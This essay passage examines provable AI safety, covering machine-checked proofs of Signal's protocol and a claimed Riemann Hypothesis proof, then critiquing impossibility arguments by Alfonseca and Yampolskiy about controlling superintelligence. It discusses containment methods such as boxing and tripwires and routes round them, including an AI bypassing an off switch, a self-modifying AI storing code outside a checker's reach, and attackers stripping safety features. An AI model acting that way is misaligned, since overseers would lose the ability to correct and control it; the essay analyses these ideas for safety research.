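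The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents wrote over six million lines of Lean and marked about 1% of the material for people to recheck. To test the system, the researchers put two old faults back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. DeepMind had an advantage, because Signal had been commissioning verification for years. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025), for example, describes how the company Cryspen helped analyse the design and code of a new part of the protocol. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost of its proof, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

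The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) describes them as the specification and a description of how the machine operates. They make up only 0.4% of the whole, but are about three times as long as the seL4 kernel. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. It doesn't cover the rest of the application, so it probably wouldn't catch a tampered version of Signal that sends copies of messages to someone else, as Tom's Hardware notes. It also doesn't cover rowhammer, in which memory cells disturb each other, unless the description of the machine allows for that.

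DeepMind's researchers report that most of their effort went into the specifications. In their words, "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". AI models helped write the specifications, but human experts reviewed every one. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, warned against letting AI both set the goals and write the proofs, which he compared to letting it sit exams it wrote itself.

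### Proofs in mathematics

A mathematician usually has a much shorter specification to check. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about a function connected with prime numbers, takes a few lines to state. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean FRO ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. A group of independent mathematicians did the same with several different checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Using several checkers guards against flaws like those Kang and Kim described in Lean.

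Because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means, people can be sure of this result without understanding the proof or trusting Claude, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped. Even in mathematics, someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim made for it. When OpenAI published Lean proofs for ten other results in 2026, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that having the proofs doesn't mean the results prove what they are said to prove.

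Most AI-written mathematics still comes without a complete machine check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI said "many" of the proofs had Lean versions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the share as about 42% of the main results. The share of manuscripts may differ, because one family can contain several proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, which human referees can easily miss in a long argument.

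These 372 families are also a selection, since OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Unlike a mathematician working on a fixed conjecture, an engineer can respond to a failed proof by redesigning the program.

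### What cheaper proofs change

If an AI can find a proof for a few hundred dollars, a sound checker has to reject fewer safe programs, and developers can afford to prove a program again after each change. This makes proposals to check every program an AI tries to run more realistic than in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro made theirs.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a specification or world model more accurate. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the revised programme funds better ways to write and audit these. AI can help by searching for cases in which a specification gives an absurd result, but she says its usefulness here still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

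The Signal proof is impressive, but it isn't the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, because it needed models of a processor and a network attacker rather than a model of the wider world. Engineers and cryptographers had spent decades making those two models precise.

No general-purpose AI system has the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues described, with a verifier at level 8 or above on their scale. For a leading language model, nobody has proved even the modest kind of property used in the neural network verification competition, let alone anything about harm.

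Individual outputs of such a model can meet the standard, for example a program that the model delivers with a valid proof of safety. The guarantee covers only that program, not the model's other outputs, such as its answers to questions about medicines.

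## Has anyone claimed what the proofs rule out?

The engineers who verified seL4 and Signal's encryption never promised a checker that judges every program correctly. The impossibility proofs may have been aimed at other people, so we can start with those named in the papers.

### The targets that Alfonseca and colleagues name

Alfonseca and colleagues aim their argument mainly at ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014). They reproduce his list of eight ways to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm. The last column of the table below adds what people would have to get right for each method to work.

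| Method | What people would do | What they would have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Isolate the AI, physically or by limiting its communication | Every channel to the outside world |
| Incentives | Make the AI depend on rewards that people control | Whether the AI wants the rewards and expects to get them |
| Stunting | Run the AI on poor hardware or give it poor data | How weak is weak enough |
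| Tripwires | Shut the AI down automatically if it becomes too dangerous | Which warning signs to use, and how fast to react |
| Direct specification | Program ethical rules into the AI | The rules |
| Domesticity | Teach the AI to act only within certain limits | The limits |
| Indirect normativity | Give the AI a procedure for choosing better moral rules | The procedure |
| Augmentation | Start from a benign system, such as a human brain, and add AI to it | Whether the result stays benign |

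None of these methods needs a program that can judge every other program. A box works the same way whatever is running inside it, and a tripwire reacts to a warning sign without predicting what the AI would have done next.

The theorem applies only because Alfonseca and colleagues also require containment to allow every harmless action, which a sealed box doesn't do. They complain that complete isolation would mean giving up the enormous potential benefits of superintelligence. They also report that Bostrom discusses the weaknesses of his methods at length, such as the risk that an AI told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. So by their own account, Bostrom offered no guarantee that the theorem could refute.

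Their other target is the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to allow one to come to harm. This is closer to the refuted standard than anything on Bostrom's list. A sound checker can stay safe by refusing whatever it can't verify, because refusing is harmless. Under the First Law, refusing can also be a violation, so a robot that is unsure has no safe option. But the law is fiction, and Asimov's stories explore how it goes wrong.

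The preprint also names four research institutes, including MIRI and CSER, as evidence that the subject attracts serious attention and money. It doesn't discuss any proposal from these institutes for proving that an AI is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it displays superintelligence. The same is true of playing chess well, yet people learned that computers had overtaken them at chess by losing games to them.

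### Four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy's target is broader. In *On Controllability of AI*, he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He considers only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

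| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with some exercise |

Yampolskiy tries to prove that none of the four can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. Against explicit control, he imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. The argument is valid, but it shows only that no machine can carry out every order, because some orders contradict themselves. A car that ignores such an order and drives on is no less safe. A specification can define what the car should do with a meaningless order, just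 as a calculator's specification can require an error message for division by zero.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control concerns Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". He replies that people improved in this way might be so different from us that the AI would be serving somebody else, and that they might even come to favour human extinction. This is a serious objection to a specification, but it doesn't involve computability theory. He gives no separate proof for the two middle kinds of control, and claims only that each trades some safety for some control.

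None of the three programmes promises what Yampolskiy means by complete control. Russell's machine may sometimes do better for people by bypassing the off switch. Under guaranteed safe AI, a computer may refuse to run a program that its owner wants to run. Yampolskiy compares people looked after by a benevolent AI to babies looked after by devoted parents. They are safer than they would be alone but are not in charge, and he regards this as a failure of control. Some advocates of provable safety would be content with that arrangement, at least for some decisions, so their disagreement with him is about what people should want.

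### What Yampolskiy says about provable safety

Yampolskiy accepts that Rice's theorem leaves room for particular designs, so researchers could in theory design a safe AI without having to judge an arbitrary one. But he expects people to face an arbitrary AI in practice. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine-learning conference, and a safety workshop there may draw 100, which suggests a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first AI as capable as a person. If they are ten times as productive as everybody else, the chance rises to about 9%.

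Attendance at workshops is a crude measure, and Yampolskiy's estimate also uses "arbitrary" to mean that the builders did not have safety in mind, whereas in Rice's theorem it means that one procedure has to work for every program. Their AI would still be one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out proving something about it. Proving anything useful might well be too hard, as it is for large neural networks today. The estimate is a good argument for regulating who may build such systems, but it doesn't show that safe ones are impossible.

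His paper also contains a useful test for impossibility claims, in a passage he quotes from Yudkowsky. To show that stable goals are impossible, Yudkowsky wrote, a proof would have to establish one of two things:

- An AI cannot copy or modify itself many times while people know that its goals are stable and that the total chance of failure is low.
- People cannot reliably tie an AI's goals to the results its programmers intended, with a low total chance of failure, as the AI's picture of the world changes.

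Both conditions refer to a *low* chance of failure, so a proof that perfect certainty is unattainable would meet neither. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't meet them either. Löb's theorem comes closer to the first because it concerns self-modification, but it limits only one way of becoming confident in a successor. It doesn't show that the chance of failure must be high.

Yampolskiy cites his opponents' caution as evidence for his own view. As one reason to think that nobody can verify an AI, he quotes Muehlhauser's warning that provable friendliness doesn't mean a 100% guarantee, but Muehlhauser was explaining what MIRI did not claim. Yampolskiy (2020) opens *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, another version of the same paper, with a remark he attributes to "young Eliezer Yudkowsky": "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!"

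Elsewhere he says that people will at best get a probabilistic proof that a system is consistent with some fixed constraints. This is very close to the definition of guaranteed safe AI, so he grants most of what its advocates want, but he objects that it wouldn't be safe enough.

He also argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence, because anyone who could predict its decisions would be just as intelligent. This may be right about exact decisions, but a guarantee rarely requires predicting those. The proof about the chess bishop, for example, holds however unpredictable the player is.

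### The strongest claims for proof

Advocates do make sweeping claims. Russell has described the problem as ensuring that systems "with an arbitrarily high degree of intelligence remain strictly under human control". The phrase "arbitrarily high" describes how intelligent a system may be, and a guarantee can cover one design however intelligent it becomes without covering every possible program. Russell was also stating a problem, and his theorems solve only simplified versions of it.

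Tegmark and Omohundro go further. Their paper is subtitled *the only path to controllable AGI*, where AGI means an AI with abilities as general as a person's. They call AGI that carries proofs, on hardware that checks them, the "only hope for a guaranteed solution to the control problem". These statements imply that a proof is necessary for a guarantee, but leave open how many systems can have such a proof.

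Their widest claim is that such a scheme could eliminate misuse. Even someone who downloaded an AI that its developer had released to everybody could not do harm with it in ways that the specifications forbid, because no powerful chip would run the offending code. This guarantee would apply to every program that anyone tried to run on those chips. We can compare it with the refuted standard clause by clause:

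- There is a single procedure, the chip's proof checker.
- It accepts any program and any proof as input.
- It always stops, because checking a proof of a given length takes a limited time.
- If it accepts a program, the program meets the specification.
- If it rejects a program, nothing follows, because the program may be safe and merely lack a proof.

The proposal is therefore nearly the same as the impossible checker, but the last clause is enough to make it possible. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval. A regulator doesn't have to find out whether every chemical is safe. It waits for a company to bring evidence about a particular drug, and keeps drugs without such evidence off the market.

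Yampolskiy quotes a different argument, by Dustin Juliano, that not every advanced AI in the world can be controlled. Even if an AI were proved safe, an attacker could extract its code, remove the safety features, and distribute the altered copy so widely that nobody could withdraw it. Chips that require proofs are meant to stop this, since the altered copy would no longer match its proof. But the defence works only if the attacker has no other powerful hardware, which depends on factories, smugglers and governments.

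The strongest claim about certainty is Tegmark's demand that harm be impossible under the laws of physics. The demand covers a few specified harms, such as a hacker launching nuclear missiles, so Rice's theorem doesn't refute it.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

The claim that a formal proof exists for any safety property that actually holds does conflict with the impossibility proofs if we read it broadly. It appears in online discussion as a version of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from Gödel's completeness theorem, but it leaves out their restriction to computers with a finite number of states.

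Some safe programs have no proof that they are safe. If every safe program had one, a search that alternates between running a program and checking possible proofs would always determine whether the program does harm, and no procedure can do that for every program.

Here is one, written for the usual axioms of mathematics:

```
WATCH():
    for each possible proof from the axioms, in order:
        if the proof is valid and ends in a contradiction:
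            HarmHumans()
```

Nearly all mathematicians believe that these axioms don't contradict each other. If they are right, WATCH runs forever and harms nobody. But a proof from the axioms that WATCH is safe would also prove that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. We could add an axiom stating that the old ones are consistent, and then prove WATCH safe. But if a version of WATCH searched the enlarged set for contradictions, we could not use that set to prove that version safe.

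The completeness theorem doesn't supply a proof either, because "WATCH never does harm" is false in some nonstandard structures that also satisfy the axioms.

No engineer would want to run WATCH, but physical systems can also have true safety properties that can't be proved, for a more ordinary reason. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Nobody launched one without authority in that time, but the safety property held because of what people happened to do, and no reasonable axioms about locks and people would have proved it.

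The claim is correct for a run of limited length. If a program starts from a fixed input and runs for a million steps without doing harm, a record of those steps proves that the run is harmless. If the length of the input is limited, we can do the same for every possible input. But such a proof can be too long to be useful. A processor that performs a billion steps a second performs 86 trillion in a day, and a person reading one step a second would need about 2.7 million years to check the record.

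Tegmark and Omohundro also state the practical point more carefully, writing that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AIs will "very likely" find and exploit a weakness. That is a good warning about launch codes, since eight zeros is one of the first things an attacker would try. But it is too strong as a general rule. If the axioms are consistent, WATCH has no weakness to find, because no attacker, however intelligent, can produce the contradiction that would set it off.

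### Does safety require perfection?

The proofs would matter much more if nothing short of perfection were safe, as Yampolskiy argues. For existential risks, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He says people would have to write the most complex software ever, get it right the first time, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He agrees that people might keep up with AI for a while, but not indefinitely.

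Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break this argument into its premises. They did the same for the arguments of other guests on the podcast, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is exaggerated. One of the premises the models inferred, which Yampolskiy left unstated, is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Koçak and colleagues conclude that Yampolskiy and LeCun agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how quickly AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures.

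A constant yearly risk of catastrophe, like a constant error rate in a world model, makes failure certain eventually. But the risk need not stay constant. The table compares a constant risk of 1% a year with two risks that start at 1% and fall:

| Risk in year *n* | Chance of no catastrophe in 100 years | In 10,000 years | In a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
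| 1% divided by *n* | 94.9% | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| 1% divided by *n*² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever is above zero if each yearly risk is below 100% and the risks add up to a finite total. In the last row they add up to about 1.6%. In the middle row the total grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually, but the chance of having avoided one stays above 50% for more than 10^29 years, far longer than Earth will be habitable.

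Engineers can reduce the risk from a real AI by fixing faults before they cause a disaster. Yampolskiy is pessimistic because the AI also keeps improving, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness among infinitely many. If attackers improve faster than defences, the risk rises and his conclusion follows. That they will is a forecast, which computability theory neither supports nor counts against. A single proof can cover infinitely many cases, so their number is not an obstacle in itself.

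Partial safety can also be worth having. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from wars, diseases and other causes, and an AI would halve that risk but add an annual risk of 0.01% of its own, for a total of 0.06%. The chance of surviving a thousand years would rise from 37% to 55%. Yampolskiy himself ends his paper by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is much better than doing nothing.

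Even if he is right that safety requires perfection, the perfection it requires is zero bugs in one system. That standard is very demanding, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. A sound checker can be right about every program it accepts, provided that its specification and its model of the world are correct.

Yampolskiy also argues that a self-modifying AI can store parts of its code outside itself, where no proof about the AI would cover them. This matters a great deal if the AI can get another computer to run the code without a check, but not at all if every piece of code has to pass the checker before it runs.

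A better argument for the theorems' relevance is that competition can make a sound checker's incompleteness dangerous. Yampolskiy argues that AI systems without safety restrictions may be more capable and so displace restricted ones. The theorem implies that a sound checker will always reject some safe programs. If some of those are valuable, companies have a reason to run them without a proof, and rivals who do the same may run dangerous ones.

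The theorem doesn't establish whether any of the rejected programs are valuable, though. When the Linux verifier rejects a useful program, developers usually do the extra work of rewriting it, because the kernel won't run it otherwise. Rewriting a powerful AI might take far more work, and a company with its own unrestricted chips could skip the check. How much this matters depends on how hard proofs are to produce and on whether governments enforce the rules.

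Some critics use the theorems against AI companies' safety promises in general. They combine Rice's theorem with evidence that attackers can hide flaws in computer chips or plant misleading examples in training data, and conclude that provable safety for general-purpose AI is computationally impossible. The evidence about chips and data is a good reason for caution. But a company that expects to find ways of keeping its AI safe has not promised a universal checker, so Rice's theorem doesn't refute its claim. Critics sometimes also rely on the theorem of Melo and colleagues, even though Melo and colleagues concluded that engineers can build infinitely many aligned systems from proven parts. The critics propose several layers of defence, verified components and a strict budget for the remaining risk, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues ask of developers.
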